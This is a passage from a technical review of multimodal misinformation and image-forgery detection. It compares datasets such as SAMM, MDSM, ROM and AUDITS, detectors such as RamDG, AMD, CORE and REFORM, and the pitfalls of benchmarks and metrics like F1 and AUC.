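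Sharma and Patil (2026), in *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?*, trained 675 simple classifiers on features from frozen image and text encoders, using three datasets. Removing the picture lowered precision by an average of 13.4 percentage points, and removing the text lowered it by 4.8. Classifiers that relied on comparing the two should have lost about as much precision either way, because both removals leave nothing to compare. However, some of these classifiers add a score for the picture to a score for the text, so they could not have measured a mismatch. The result shows how well a detector can do with the picture alone, but it is weaker evidence about networks designed to compare pictures with text.

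### Many deceivers leave the mismatch in

The Paris composite matched its caption, but other fakes don't. *IDO* (2026) measured the mismatch between picture and text in news data and found it significantly larger on average in fake news than in real news. *Exposing Cross-Modal Consistency for Fake News Detection in Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes a common way of making fake clips, in which someone adds invented subtitles and a voiceover to stock footage or stolen video, and the words diverge from what the viewer sees. *Decoupling Consistency and Conflict across MLLM Layers for Fake News Detection* (2026) argues that the decisive evidence lies in a few conflicts within posts that are otherwise consistent.

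These collections contain only fakes that somebody recognised, and a mismatch between picture and text makes a fake easier to recognise. So they probably understate how often deceivers coordinate the two, though nobody can tell by how much.

### How SAMM changes a face and a name together

SAMM, the dataset that Shen and colleagues built, contains 260,970 pairs of news pictures and captions about people. About 111,000 are original, 80,000 have a swapped face and name, and 69,000 have a changed expression and matching emotional words. For a swap, the program works in four steps:

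1. It picks a random celebrity from a collection of names and photographs, and puts that face on someone in a news picture with one of two face-swapping tools, SimSwap or InfoSwap.
2. A language model, Qwen2.5, lists the people whom the caption names.
3. A vision-language model, Qwen2-VL, looks at the original face and picks the name that belongs to it.
4. The program replaces that name with the celebrity's.

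For expression changes, Qwen2-VL first classifies a face as happy or sad. HFGI or StyleCLIP then edits the face to show the opposite emotion, and Qwen2.5 adds a phrase expressing that emotion to the caption without changing the event described. The team checked 500 results from each task performed by the two Qwen models and found more than 95% acceptable.

The altered pictures and captions match only fairly superficially. Because the program picks celebrities at random, the new name fits the new face but the rest of the caption still describes somebody else. One SAMM caption falsely describes a Dubai prince outside a court in Port-au-Prince, accused of kidnapping a child in Haiti. The emotional edits can also produce clumsy prose, such as a caption describing the Greek politician Yannis Varoufakis as "under a cloud due to his current sadness". A network might learn to recognise such phrases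 without using the picture.

### RamDG, which looks up the people in the caption

A reader who knows something about the prince would doubt the story from Haiti. Shen and colleagues built a detector, RamDG, that uses this kind of background knowledge. It searches a database for each name in the caption and retrieves three photographs of the person, along with the person's gender, year of birth, occupation and main achievements. RamDG adds the written facts to the end of the caption and uses cross-attention to compare the news picture with a photograph from the database. During training, a contrastive loss pulls each person's entry towards news about that person and away from news about others. RamDG outputs a verdict and the type of manipulation, draws a box around the altered face and marks each altered word.

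RamDG was right about 94.66% of SAMM's test pairs, against 92.43% for HAMMER. The team also retrained it with some of the facts missing.

| Facts supplied to RamDG | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 91.00% |
| Photographs only | 91.17% |
| Written facts only | 93.73% |
| Everything except occupation | 93.25% |
| Everything except main achievements | 93.48% |
| Everything | 94.66% |

Without outside facts, RamDG did worse than HAMMER, so its whole lead comes from those facts. Nearly all of the benefit comes from written facts, especially a person's occupation. This makes sense for SAMM, where a random celebrity is placed in a story about someone else's profession. If a forger replaced one politician with another, such facts would help less because they would contradict less of the story.

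Another test complicates this explanation. The team selected test pairs about people who were absent from the training data, and supplied no facts about them. RamDG was still right 94.1% of the time, compared with 92.0% for HAMMER. HAMMER's score barely changed, so these pairs were probably not easier than the rest. RamDG therefore seems to gain most from having had the facts during training, and little of its accuracy on SAMM seems to come from looking them up when it judges a new pair. This makes it more useful for checking stories about unknown people.

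HAMMER's own scores weaken the argument even more, because SAMM was built on the expectation that detectors like HAMMER would struggle once picture and text agreed. HAMMER was right 92% of the time on SAMM, compared with 86% on DGM4, where many pairs didn't match. It also located altered faces slightly better on SAMM (an average IoU of 0.78 against 0.76) and altered words much better (an F1 of 0.84 against 0.71).

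Every fake in SAMM contains a face edited with one of four tools, all published between 2020 and 2022, and the training pairs use the same four. A network could therefore do well by learning the traces those tools leave and ignoring the caption.

### MDSM, with captions written by a model

Zhang and colleagues made a larger dataset, MDSM, with 441,423 pairs from The Guardian, The New York Times, The Washington Post, USA Today and the BBC. Its fakes come in five forms:

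| Picture | Caption |
|---|---|
| Swapped face | Original caption with the new person's name |
| Swapped face | New text written by Qwen2-VL |
| Changed expression or age | Original caption |
| Changed expression or age | New text written by Qwen2-VL |
| Untouched | New text written by Qwen2-VL |

Qwen2-VL writes new text from the picture, altered or not, and the names of the people in it, including any inserted person. The result is a fluent story about the people shown, without the remnants of an old caption that SAMM's swaps contain.

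The team's detector, AMD, builds on Florence-2, a small vision-language model. It collects signs of manipulation in a separate place so that training disturbs Florence-2's general knowledge as little as possible:

1. AMD turns the picture and the question into lists of numbers, and inserts some extra lists between them, called artifact tokens. At the start these describe nothing.
2. A frozen encoder processes the whole sequence, which mixes information from the picture and the text into the artifact tokens. A small classifier reads only those tokens and has to decide whether the pair is manipulated. Since the encoder can't change, training adjusts the tokens until they pick up useful signs.
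3. AMD throws away the processed picture and text and puts the original versions back beside the enriched tokens.
4. A second encoder and a decoder turn this sequence into an answer. The answer is one of six options, such as "Both face swap and text fabrication", and includes the position of an altered face.

The fourth step, which Zhang and colleagues call manipulation-oriented reasoning, adds training tasks, though AMD writes no argument. The network has to locate the altered face and judge the pair twice, once by relating the picture to the text and once by relating the text to the picture. When the team trained on The New York Times, the artifact tokens raised average accuracy from 77% to 83%. The later additions raised accuracy by about one more percentage point, but they raised the average precision for naming the type of manipulation from 0.47 to 0.69.

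### What happens at another newspaper

A detector for newsrooms has to work on outlets that did not supply its training data. Zhang and colleagues trained each detector on one outlet and tested it on all five. Accuracy, as defined in their appendix, is the share of picture-caption pairs correctly classed as real or fake. Their main averages, 83.96% and 88.18% for AMD, include the outlet used for training, which the table separates from the other four. FKA-Owl is a detector built on a vision-language model about 24 times the size of AMD.

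| Detector | Trained on | Accuracy on that outlet | Average on the four others | Average on all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAMMER | New York Times | 79.2% | 68.9% | 71.0% |
| FKA-Owl | New York Times | 94.7% | 78.8% | 81.6% |
| AMD | New York Times | 92.2% | 81.9% | 84.0% |
| HAMMER | Guardian | 78.5% | 73.3% | 74.3% |
| FKA-Owl | Guardian | 92.6% | 82.0% | 84.1% |
| AMD | Guardian | 91.4% | 87.4% | 88.2% |

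AMD scores 10 points lower on other outlets when trained on The New York Times, and 4 points lower when trained on The Guardian. FKA-Owl scores higher than AMD on the training outlet in both cases, but its score drops more on the others. The same face-editing tools and text-writing model produced the fakes for all five outlets, so the drop must come from the news material, for example from differences in subject, house style or picture processing. The experiment doesn't test a new editing tool, which would add further difficulty.

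### Agreement has not been shown to defeat detectors

Zhang and colleagues also trained the same detectors on The Guardian's part of DGM4. If detection were hard because picture and text agree, the detectors should score lower on MDSM than on DGM4.

| Detector | DGM4, Guardian | MDSM, Guardian | DGM4, three other outlets | MDSM, same three outlets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAMMER | 78.3% | 78.5% | 61.2% | 77.1% |
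| FKA-Owl | 83.0% | 92.6% | 68.3% | 82.5% |
| AMD | 84.6% | 91.4% | 71.1% | 88.4% |

Every score is at least as high on the coordinated pairs, so the results don't support the claim that coordination defeats these detectors. They also don't prove that coordination makes detection easier, because the two datasets differ in size, share of genuine pairs and kinds of edit. In *CORE* (2026), HAMMER trained on the full MDSM dataset was right 86% of the time, compared with 80% for AMD.

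The most likely explanation is that trained networks detect traces of face editing, such as SimSwap's blending, which they can do whether or not the caption contradicts the picture. MDSM's four editing tools are SimSwap, StyleCLIP, HFGI and e4s, none newer than 2023, and SAMM also used the first three to make fakes.

The experiment could give each edited photograph two captions, one that clashes with it and one that agrees. If accuracy fell only with the agreeing caption, the detector would depend on the mismatch. Editing the test faces with a tool absent from training would show how much of the accuracy comes from recognizing traces of tools the detector was trained on.

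The closest published experiment trained detectors on 3,000 pairs drawn from three datasets and tested them on a fourth. HAMMER was right 46.5% of the time on MDSM, where picture and text agree, and 47.2% of the time on DGM4, where they do not. It failed to carry over to new data in both cases, so its low score on MDSM is not evidence of the predicted failure.

### A real photograph with an invented story

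When only the text is false, the face has no editing traces, and a caption written to suit the picture doesn't contradict it. AMD, trained on The New York Times, had an average precision of 0.88 for changed expressions and 0.80 for fabricated text. On the other outlets, these fell to 0.71 and 0.58. Many of the pairs with fabricated text also contain an edited face, so the text figures may overstate how well the detector works when the photograph is genuine. HAMMER showed the same weakness on OmniFake.

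Even these modest scores may come largely from detecting machine-written text rather than false claims. In MDSM, genuine captions come from news outlets and Qwen2-VL wrote the fabricated ones, so a network can learn to recognise the model's prose. AMD kept some of its accuracy on text from four other models, including LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl, which suggests that it recognises features common to machine-written captions. Such a detector could also flag true captions that a newsroom has shortened or translated with a language model.

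A related problem is that the pipeline labels all of Qwen2-VL's text as fabricated without checking whether any of it is true. Given an image of two ministers at a podium, for example, the model might name them correctly and write that they held a press conference. That caption may be accurate, but MDSM would still count a detector as wrong for accepting it.

### CORE, which looks for conflicts

Two detectors from 2026 are meant to work without relying on the traces that particular tools leave. One is CORE, the conflict training that Shen and colleagues also tested on NewsCLIPpings. The table compares HAMMER's accuracy with that of two small models, trained with and without CORE, for different amounts of training data.

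| Training data | HAMMER | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | With CORE | Gemma 3 4B | With CORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDSM, 100 pairs | 48.1% | 50.3% | 69.0% | 49.8% | 68.4% |
| MDSM, 750 pairs | 62.2% | 60.3% | 74.5% | 63.0% | 82.0% |
| MDSM, all pairs | 86.1% | 87.2% | 88.5% | 87.1% | 87.6% |
| SAMM, all pairs | 92.3% | 92.5% | 96.7% | 93.1% | 97.1% |

On MDSM, CORE leads by nearly 20 points with 100 training examples and by about one point with all of them. It is therefore most useful when a new kind of fake appears and few examples exist. On MMFakeBench, the models with CORE reached 78% to 79% with 350 training pairs, while the best detector without it scored 68%, below the 70% that calling every pair false would score.

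The small numbers of pairs don't include some relevant earlier training. Shen and colleagues made CORE's 14,000 annotated conflicts from SAMM, so CORE had already trained on fakes from three of the four face-editing tools behind MDSM. When the team increased the annotated conflicts to 38,000, accuracy on other datasets fell slightly, and they suspect that the model had begun to overfit to SAMM's artifacts. The comparison on SAMM itself also favours CORE, because CORE trained on conflicts made from that dataset. The team checked its training data for overlap with four other test sets, but not with SAMM.

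One ablation suggests that CORE's accuracy gain does not come from learning to write explanations. After training on 500 MDSM pairs, accuracy was 74% with CORE's full conflict training and 70% with none of it. It was 59% when the team trained the model to explain conflicts without first pushing apart its representations of conflicting elements.

CORE was also tested on 100 false items, mostly about 2025 events too recent to be in its underlying model's training data. It detected 74 of them, compared with 52 for FKA-Owl and 48 for HAMMER. A program that always answered "fake" would have scored 100%, because the test included no genuine items. The test therefore doesn't measure how many true stories from the same period CORE would have rejected.

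### REFORM, which learns from written rationales

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Forensic Reasoning for Generalizable Multimodal Manipulation Detection*, make much greater use of written reasons. Their dataset, ROM, gives each of its 704,456 pairs a short rationale for its label. It also adds replaced backgrounds and fully generated pictures to the kinds of fake in MDSM. InternVL3.5, a large vision-language model, wrote the rationales after receiving the correct answer. Human auditors checked 350 rationales and found that they mentioned about 84% of the visual evidence and 82% of the textual evidence.

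The detector, REFORM, has one decoder that writes a rationale and another that gives the verdict. Training has three stages:

1. The rationale decoder learns to reproduce InternVL's explanations while most of the network stays frozen.
2. Both decoders train together, with a penalty if the internal representations of the rationale and the verdict differ too much.
3. The model generates eight answers to each question, and reinforcement learning favours the ones that earn more reward. An answer earns reward for the right verdict, the right location and the right format. It also earns reward if a small separate network, reading only the rationale, can work out which type of manipulation the verdict names.

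REFORM beat AMD in each of the team's comparisons. The figures are average accuracy over all outlets, including the training outlet.

| Dataset | Training outlet | HAMMER | AMD | REFORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROM | New York Times | 72.4% | 85.9% | 88.2% |
| ROM | Guardian | 73.9% | 78.3% | 81.5% |
| DGM4 | Guardian | 65.5% | 74.5% | 76.7% |

In the first of these settings, a version of REFORM without rationales was 84.9% accurate. Learning to write rationales raised accuracy to 87.8%, so they seem to help the network learn. The remaining steps raised it to 88.2%. On outlets it was not trained on, REFORM was about 86% accurate after training on The New York Times but 78% after training on The Guardian.

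REFORM's result on MMFakeBench, whose fakes include manual edits that REFORM had never seen, is much weaker than it looks. Wang and colleagues report an F1 of 0.749 on the 1,000 validation pairs, compared with at most 0.52 for larger vision-language models, but REFORM's accuracy was only 64.7%. The set has 700 false pairs and 300 genuine ones, so the reported recall of 75.4% and precision of 74.5% imply that REFORM caught 528 of the false pairs but also flagged 181 of the genuine ones. These counts match the reported accuracy, since REFORM classified 528 + 119 = 647 pairs correctly.

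REFORM's F1 thus covers only the false pairs, and a program that flagged every pair would score 0.82 on that measure. REFORM wrongly flagged 60% of the genuine pairs. The other models' scores are consistent with an F1 averaged over both classes. Averaged that way, REFORM's F1 would be about 0.58, still the best in the table by a small margin.

REFORM's two decoders work in parallel, and its verdict does not depend on the explanation it writes. Users can switch the explanations off, which makes REFORM about 13 times faster and leaves every verdict unchanged. A journalist who finds a flaw in an explanation therefore learns little about whether the verdict is right.

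### Vision-language models without special training

Vision-language models that had not been fine-tuned did only slightly better than guessing on NewsCLIPpings. On the newer datasets, published results vary so much that the question asked and the scoring method evidently matter as much as the model.

| Test | Models | Question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAMM, in Shen and colleagues (2025) | Four, including Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Genuine or not, after a warning about altered faces and emotions | 55% to 64% |
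| MDSM, in Zhang and colleagues | Seven, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 | Six options, with coordinates for altered faces | 22% to 39% |
| MDSM, in *CORE* | Four, including Qwen3-VL-235B | Not specified | 51% to 57% |
| ROM, in Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 | Ten options, with coordinates for altered faces | 43% and 44% |

Always answering "fake" on SAMM would be about 57% accurate. The best of the four models beat that by seven points, and the worst, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, was below it at 55%. But Qwen2.5-VL-72B had an AUC of 0.77, so its scores separated real from fake better than its yes-or-no answers did, and a different cut-off would probably have raised its accuracy.

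The 22% to 39% scores on MDSM are stranger, because guessing between real and fake should give 50%. A model that nearly always answered "no manipulation" would score roughly the share of genuine pairs, which could be a third or less. If that is what happened, a program that called every pair manipulated would have scored well above 60%, and HAMMER's 69% on unfamiliar outlets would be little evidence that it can detect manipulation. Qwen3-VL-235B scored 33% in one MDSM test and 56% in the other. Zhang and colleagues' prompt also told the models not to write out any analysis, which may have lowered their accuracy.

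Asking a model to look for contradictions doesn't help much by itself. When Shen and colleagues told models to name two conflicting elements before answering, the 90-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 judged 53.5% of MDSM pairs correctly, compared with 50.8% in their ordinary test.

The newest models with published results do better on a broader test. *OmniVL-Guard* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracies of 73.7% for GPT-5, 74.5% for Gemini 3 and 73.0% for Seed 1.6. That test mixes false text, altered or generated pictures, videos and picture-text pairs, so it doesn't show how the models do on coordinated news pairs. All three were poor at marking what had changed, scoring about 20 out of 100 for pictures. Newer models may well do better at both.

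### When no record contradicts the story

*OmniVL-Guard Pro* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a vision-language model tools so that it can cover events more recent than its training data. The model can search the web for an event, enlarge part of a picture, extract frames from a video and outline a suspicious region. The team noticed that such a model sometimes reaches the right verdict through steps that don't support it, so a second model checks during training whether the evidence gathered justifies the answer.

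Search helps only if someone has published something relevant to the claim. Suppose a website publishes a genuine photograph of a minister leaving a hotel, with a caption saying she had just met a lobbyist there. The picture has no editing traces, the caption fits it, and such a meeting would be ordinary. The picture and caption would be the same whether or not the meeting took place. A detector that receives only the picture and caption must therefore give the same answer in both cases and be wrong in one of them, however much data it was trained on.

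An altered photograph would contain slightly more evidence. If someone had pasted the lobbyist's face beside the minister, a detector trained on the editing tool might still recognise its traces, unless repeated compression had destroyed them. Otherwise, the evidence would have to come from outside the file, from the hotel, the photographer or the two people themselves.

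## Choosing a benchmark and reading its results

TruFor, the localisation network that uses a learned camera fingerprint, scores very differently from one dataset to another. In *GIFTBench*, Dou, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran one trained version of it on twelve datasets. Its F1 was 0.87 on Columbia, a small set of spliced photographs, and 0.09 on BR-Gen, the collection of scenery redrawn by inpainting models. Readers need to know what each dataset contains to interpret these scores.

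### The main benchmarks

The oldest sets are small because people made the forgeries by hand. Columbia, CASIA, COVERAGE and NIST16 contain splices, copy-moves and removals, and IMD2020 contains edited pictures collected from the internet. Many localisation papers still report scores on them, which allows comparison with older methods but gives little information about AI edits. The table takes the sizes of these five sets from *IMDL-BenCo* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2024). Published sizes sometimes differ. For AutoSplice, the set of news photographs edited with DALL-E 2, Dou and colleagues list 110,000 images, while *Multi-axis Analysis of Image Manipulation Localization* (Nichols, Appapogu and colleagues, 2026) lists 5,894.

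The table starts with still images, continues with video from FaceForensics++ onwards, and ends with image-text pairs from NewsCLIPpings onwards.

| Benchmark | Year | Size | What is manipulated | Labels | Question to use it for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia | 2006 | 180 altered, 183 authentic | Splices | Masks | Can a detector outline a pasted region? |
| CASIA v1 and v2 | 2013 | 6,043 altered, 7,491 authentic | Splices, copy-moves | Masks | Can it find ordinary manual edits after training on similar ones? |
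| COVERAGE | 2016 | 100 altered, 100 authentic | Copy-moves beside similar genuine objects | Masks | Can it tell a copy from a lookalike? |
| NIST16 | 2016 | 564 altered | Splices, copy-moves, removals | Masks | Can it handle several kinds of manual edit? |
| IMD2020 | 2020 | 2,010 altered, 414 authentic | Edited pictures from the internet | Masks | Does it work on forgeries that people actually made? |
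| GenImage | 2023 | Over 2 million, about half generated | Whole image, eight generators | Real or generated | Does it recognise a generator missing from training? |
| DiQuID | 2025 | 95,839 altered | Inpainted objects | Masks | Can it find convincing AI edits? |
| BR-Gen | 2025 | 150,000 altered | Inpainted scenery | Masks | Does it work when the edit is not an object? |
| MIMLv2 | 2025 | 246,212 altered | Handmade forgeries from the web | Masks drawn by a network | Better suited to training than to testing |
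| LocateEdit-Bench | 2026 | 231,000 altered | Instruction-based edits | Masks drawn by a network | Can it find edits made from a written instruction? |
| AIGI-26 | 2026 | 126,600 generated, as many photographs | Whole image, 26 generators | Real or generated | Does it work on generators of 2025 and 2026? |
| GIFTBench | 2026 | 115,013 altered | Manual-style and AI edits | Masks, type of edit, type of target | Which kind of unfamiliar edit makes it fail? |
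| AUDITS | 2026 | 530,640, of which 13% authentic | AI edits of news and everyday photographs | Masks, and quality ratings for a sample | How much do source, technique, size and visible quality matter? |
| FaceForensics++ | 2019 | 4,000 altered videos, 1,000 authentic | Faces | Type of manipulation, masks | Can it detect older face edits? |
| AV-Deepfake1M | 2023 | 860,039 altered videos | A few words and the matching frames | Altered stretch of time | Can it find a brief edit? |
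| FakeSV | 2023 | 5,538 videos | False news on Chinese short-video sites, by any method | Real, fake or debunking | Can it recognise false news in short videos? |
| GroundLie360 | 2025 | 2,044 videos | Misleading posts, by any method | Where and how a video misleads | Can it find the misleading part? |
| RA-Bench | 2026 | 16,056 generated clips, 1,830 real | Whole clip, nine generators | Real or generated | Can it detect faked footage of news events? |
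| NewsCLIPpings | 2021 | 988,000 pairs | Nothing, since a genuine picture has the wrong caption | Match or mismatch | Can it detect an out-of-context image? |
| DGM4 | 2023 | 230,000 pairs | Faces, words or both | Type, rectangle, altered words | Can it find conflicting edits? |
| MMFakeBench | 2024 | 11,000 pairs | Text, picture or the match between them | Four classes | Can it tell which part is false? |
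| SAMM | 2025 | 260,970 pairs | Faces, with words changed to agree | Type, rectangle, altered words | Can it detect coordinated manipulation? |
| MDSM | 2025 | 441,423 pairs | Faces, with model-written captions | Type, rectangle | Does it work on another news outlet? |

The size column also shows which sets can measure false alarms. CASIA v1 and NIST16 can't, because they have no authentic pictures.

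### The same test with different training

Ma and colleagues built a shared codebase, IMDL-BenCo, because teams had trained and scored their localisation networks in incompatible ways. It contains eight networks, a single implementation of each metric and two training recipes. One recipe uses only CASIA v2, and the other mixes five datasets. After training on CASIA v2, TruFor had an average F1 of 0.58 across four test sets, slightly ahead of IML-ViT's 0.57. After training on the mixture, IML-ViT led by 0.72 to 0.63. Two papers that each reported only one of these results could therefore name different winners.

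Dou and colleagues added a third recipe, training on their own GIFTBench. The table gives TruFor's F1.

| Test set | Trained on CASIA v2 | Trained on the mixture | Trained on GIFTBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA v1 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| NIST16 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| AutoSplice | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.92 |
| BR-Gen | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.57 |

Training on GIFTBench, which includes AI edits, greatly improves results on the two AI-edited test sets but worsens them on the older ones. Networks trained on one kind of edit and tested on another mostly missed the edits and seldom marked authentic areas as edited. When an image was edited with an unfamiliar tool, a network is therefore more likely to produce a blank mask than to mark the wrong area.

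Similar codebases exist for other tasks. *DeepfakeBench* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies the same rules to 15 face-forgery detectors and nine datasets, and *ForensicHub* (2025) covers four tasks with 42 models and 23 datasets. These codebases make comparisons fair, but an old dataset still doesn't represent current fakes.

### One name for several metrics

Ma and colleagues also found that papers use "F1" for different calculations. In the earlier example of a 20-by-20 edit and a predicted square shifted by 10 pixels, the ordinary F1 is 0.5. "Macro" F1 averages this with the F1 for the authentic pixels, 0.98, to give 0.74. "Micro" F1 counts both classes together and gives 0.96, the same as pixel accuracy. A blank mask has an ordinary F1 of zero but a macro F1 of 0.49.

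Pixel-level AUC can also overstate a detector's accuracy. If a detector catches 90% of the 400 edited pixels and wrongly marks 10% of the 9,600 authentic ones, it marks 360 edited pixels and 960 authentic ones. Its F1 is only 0.42, although an AUC curve through that point can be well above 0.9. After training on CASIA v2, ManTra-Net has an average pixel AUC of 0.78 but an average F1 of 0.12. The two metrics can also rank networks differently. In *OCBI* (2026), a new network has a higher F1 than its rival on all five test sets, but the rival has the higher average AUC.

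### Benchmarks that reward the wrong skill

GenImage combines the ImageNet photographs with about as many images from eight generators. Researchers usually train a detector on images from one generator and measure its accuracy on all eight. Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) noted in *Fake or JPEG?* that the photographs are JPEGs, mostly saved at quality 96, while the generated images are PNGs, a format that discards no detail. Each generator also produces images of one size, such as 512 by 512 pixels for Stable Diffusion, while the photographs vary in size.

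Researchers tested whether detectors relied on file format to identify generated images. When they saved the test images as JPEGs at quality 95, a change that is hard to see, average accuracy fell to 54%. Compression might have lowered accuracy by erasing the generators' traces, so they also tested photographs of faces stored as PNGs. A detector trained on Midjourney images classified 80% of these photographs as real. This rose to 95% after compression at quality 95 and to 100% at quality 60. Photographs contain no generator traces to erase, so the detector must have treated compression itself as a sign of authenticity.

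Image size mattered too. Detectors made more mistakes on photographs whose dimensions were close to those of the generated images in their training set.

To remove both shortcuts, Grommelt and colleagues trained only on photographs saved at quality 96 and compressed the generated images to match. For the three generators with 512-by-512 output, they kept only photographs with sides of 450 to 550 pixels. This cut the training set from about 320,000 images to 75,000. Average accuracy across all generators still rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and from 74.1% to 85.8% for Swin-T, a transformer.

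Although some scores rose, detectors trained on Stable Diffusion lost about seven points on images from Wukong, which have the same dimensions as Stable Diffusion's. The original benchmark had therefore overstated how well detectors transfer between generators with the same image size, and its training data had made them worse on generators with other image sizes. Grommelt and colleagues list the same difference in file format for several other collections, including Ojha and colleagues', so some accuracies on those images may partly reflect compression.

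NIST16 is flawed in a different way because many of its 564 pictures are near-copies of one another with almost the same mask. If a team splits them at random into training and test sets, a network can memorize where the edit was. PSCC-Net had an F1 of 0.74 after further training on part of NIST16, but 0.21 or 0.37 under the two training recipes that exclude it. Some of that gap is the ordinary benefit of training on similar material. Ma and colleagues removed the near-copies to make NIST16-C, which has 183 pictures.

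A program can score well on some benchmarks just by finding the main subject of each picture. *Image Forgery Detection under Generative and Composited Background Replacement* (2026) tests detectors on pictures in which a new background replaces the original. A program that marks everything except the subject as edited has an average F1 of 0.82 on these pictures, without looking for any trace of editing. On the local edits in the same test, the best detector's F1 was 0.44.

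### AUDITS: news photographs against everyday ones

Most test sets differ from the training data in several ways at once, so a lower score doesn't show which difference caused it. Nichols and colleagues built AUDITS, published in May 2026, to separate four of these differences: the source of the picture, the editing technique, the size of the edit, and how realistic it looks.

AUDITS has 311,989 pictures from The Guardian, the BBC, USA Today and The Washington Post, and 218,651 from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The edits were made with eleven diffusion-based techniques, including Stable Diffusion, a Flux inpainting model and Adobe Firefly. Nine of the techniques replace an object, one removes an object and one inserts an object. The replacements are usually of the same kind, for example one cat for another, so AUDITS tests whether a detector can find edited pixels but is of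 little use for testing whether it can detect changes of meaning.

The team held back some techniques for testing. The table gives pixel-level AUC for MMFusion, the network that combines several forensic filters.

| Training photographs | Test photographs | Techniques in training | Unseen techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | News | 0.968 | 0.738 |
| Everyday | Everyday | 0.967 | 0.644 |
| News | Everyday | 0.923 | 0.570 |
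| Everyday | News | 0.886 | 0.565 |

MMFusion's score on news photographs falls by 23 points out of 100 when the editing technique is new to it. A new source lowers the score less. The network trained on everyday photographs drops eight points on news photographs, and the one trained on news photographs drops between four and five points on everyday ones. The paper's text gives the eight-point drop for the network trained on news, but its table of results shows the reverse. When both the technique and the source are new, MMFusion's results are close to guessing.

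Verdicts on whole images worsened more with the change of source. PSCC-Net, trained on everyday photographs, had an AUC of 0.93 on other everyday photographs and 0.41 on news photographs, which is worse than guessing. A newsroom should therefore give little weight to scores from a benchmark that has no press photographs.

The AUCs in the table cover only altered pictures. When Nichols and colleagues added untouched photographs and used ordinary masks, MMFusion's AUC fell from 0.968 to 0.830, so the network also gives high scores to areas of authentic pictures. The corresponding AUC for unseen techniques is 0.769, but that test set seems to contain no untouched photographs, so the smaller gap between these two figures doesn't mean that new techniques matter less.

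The team tried several published methods for improving performance on unfamiliar data and concluded that none helps consistently. One of them, SWAD, averages a network's weights over many training steps. In all four settings, it raised MMFusion's AUC on unseen techniques by four to seven points but lowered that of EVP, another localisation network.

TruFor's training in this study may have gone wrong, which casts doubt on part of the comparison. It had an AUC of only 0.594 when trained on AUDITS news pictures and tested on others from the same set, although it found most inpainted regions after retraining on DiQuID.

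### Edit size and visible quality

Edits cover less than a quarter of the frame in about half of the altered news pictures and over 80% of the altered everyday pictures. Detectors generally had a higher AUC on small edits than on large ones. On large edits, they marked few pixels, but most of the pixels they marked had been edited.

Nichols and colleagues attribute the higher AUC on small edits to the large authentic area around them, which favours a network that tends to label pixels authentic. This bias would raise pixel accuracy, but AUC depends only on how pixels rank, so the explanation is incomplete. The content of large edits may matter more. In AUDITS, detectors transferred well to edited people and poorly to edited sky, and Dou and colleagues found that background edits tend to be larger and have weaker borders.

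The team measured visible quality by showing 4,950 pictures to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with three people judging each. The workers saw each picture beside a copy with the edited region marked, and said whether the object looked realistic. Majority votes gave 1,905 high-quality edits and 1,507 low-quality ones. EVP's AUC on news pictures was 0.807 for the high-quality edits and 0.809 for the low-quality ones, and no detector's results differed by much more than two points between the two groups. Edits that looked clumsy to people were about as hard for the networks to detect as realistic ones, so a detector may miss a fake that readers would easily spot.

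*Can You Find the Edit When Nothing Looks Wrong?* (2026) reaches a different conclusion with a stricter comparison. It edits the same target in each photograph twice, once plausibly and once so that the result makes no sense, and reports the relative gap in IoU:

gap = (IoU on odd edits − IoU on plausible edits) / IoU on odd edits

The gap is relative, so a network with an IoU of 0.50 on odd edits and 0.40 on plausible ones has a gap of 20%. The test covered nine public localisation networks, and the plausible edits were harder for networks of quite different designs. AUDITS examined whether an object looked realistic, not whether it belonged in the scene, and it compared different pictures, so the two results can both be right.

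### Pixels changed outside the mask

When an editing tool regenerates the whole image, an ordinary mask still labels every pixel outside the intended edit as authentic. A detector that correctly flags changes in those pixels loses points, but counting the pixels as part of the edit would reward detectors for flagging areas unrelated to the intended change.

Nichols and colleagues therefore compare each edited picture with its original and sort pixels into three classes:

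- Manipulated pixels are inside the mask.
- Ambiguous pixels are outside the mask but differ visibly from the original. The team averages the squared differences in red, green and blue and sets the limit at 0.0025. If colour values run from 0 to 1, that is a change of about 13 of 255 levels in each channel.
- Authentic pixels are all the others.

Ambiguous pixels still count as unaltered, but with half the usual weight. Suppose an editor changes 400 pixels inside the mask and visibly alters 300 outside it, and a detector marks all 700. With an ordinary mask, the 300 pixels outside count as false positives and the F1 is 0.73. If they are labeled ambiguous, they count as 150 false positives and the F1 is 0.84. If the score ignored them, the F1 would be 1.

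The half weight is a compromise, since it still penalises a detector for marking pixels that did change. The labels also require the original picture, so nobody can add them to a collection of fakes whose originals are lost. Pasting the edited region back into the original would leave no ambiguous pixels, but Nichols and colleagues rejected this because most people who use these tools publish the output as it is.

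### Labels that hide the tactic

Video benchmarks have a coarser version of the same problem. Suppose a test has 100 false videos, of which 50 are generated and 50 are old footage with a new claim. One detector catches all the generated videos and none of the old footage, and another catches half of each. If the videos are labeled only "real" or "fake", both detectors have a recall of 50%. In a newsroom where most false videos are old footage, the first detector would miss most of them, while the second would catch about half.

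Braun and colleagues found that 42 of the 51 methods they reviewed predict only a two-way label. In 21 of the papers, the developers explain how their method detects a particular tactic, but 15 of these tested it only on datasets without tactic labels, so their results can't confirm the explanation. Five of the eleven tactics in the review have no labels in any of the 27 datasets: staged scenes, one-sided facts, dubbing, impersonation and emotional portrayal.

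Labeling each manipulation by tactic makes it possible to see which ones a detector misses. The developers of the M3A dataset trained a detector on binary labels but scored it separately for each tactic. Its AUC was 1.0 on fully generated posts but 0.5, no better than guessing, on posts where only the name of the person shown had been changed.

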